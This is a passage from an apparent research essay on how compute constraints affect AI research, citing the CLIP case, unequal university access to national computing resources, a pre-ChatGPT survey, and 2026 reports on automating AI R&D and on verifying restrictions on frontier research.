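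Adapting to limited compute can slow science even when it keeps individual researchers productive. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, whose success many people first credited to its method of matching images with captions. About three years later, more controlled experiments found that this method mattered less than people had thought. Academics are well placed to run such experiments, but they often avoid those that require pre-training. A field can then keep building on a mistaken explanation because the people most interested in testing it have chosen questions that need less compute.

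Extra compute might lead some of them back, as it moved the supercomputer users in Boudou and McKeon's study towards newer topics. But access is uneven among universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of users of national computing resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time.

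### Evidence since ChatGPT

The Georgetown survey ended four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In Hao and colleagues' data, papers on foundation models rose from 2% of accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024, so a new survey would reach many more people who work with large models. They might worry more about compute than the 2022 respondents did, but the median of four GPUs suggests that many could do their work with models that companies had already trained.

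More recent evidence is mostly about different questions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about whether AI systems could take over AI research. Possible constraints came up in 16 transcripts, with compute mentioned in 11 and data in five. In the Georgetown survey, by contrast, data had stopped projects more often than compute had. However, the interviewees were discussing the future of automated research, and some considered limited compute an engineering problem that developers could solve by building more of it.

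*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits the most advanced AI research. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people do research relevant to frontier AI. Researchers at the leading companies know what their teams would do with more chips or more colleagues, but a general survey with a few hundred responses is likely to include very few of them.
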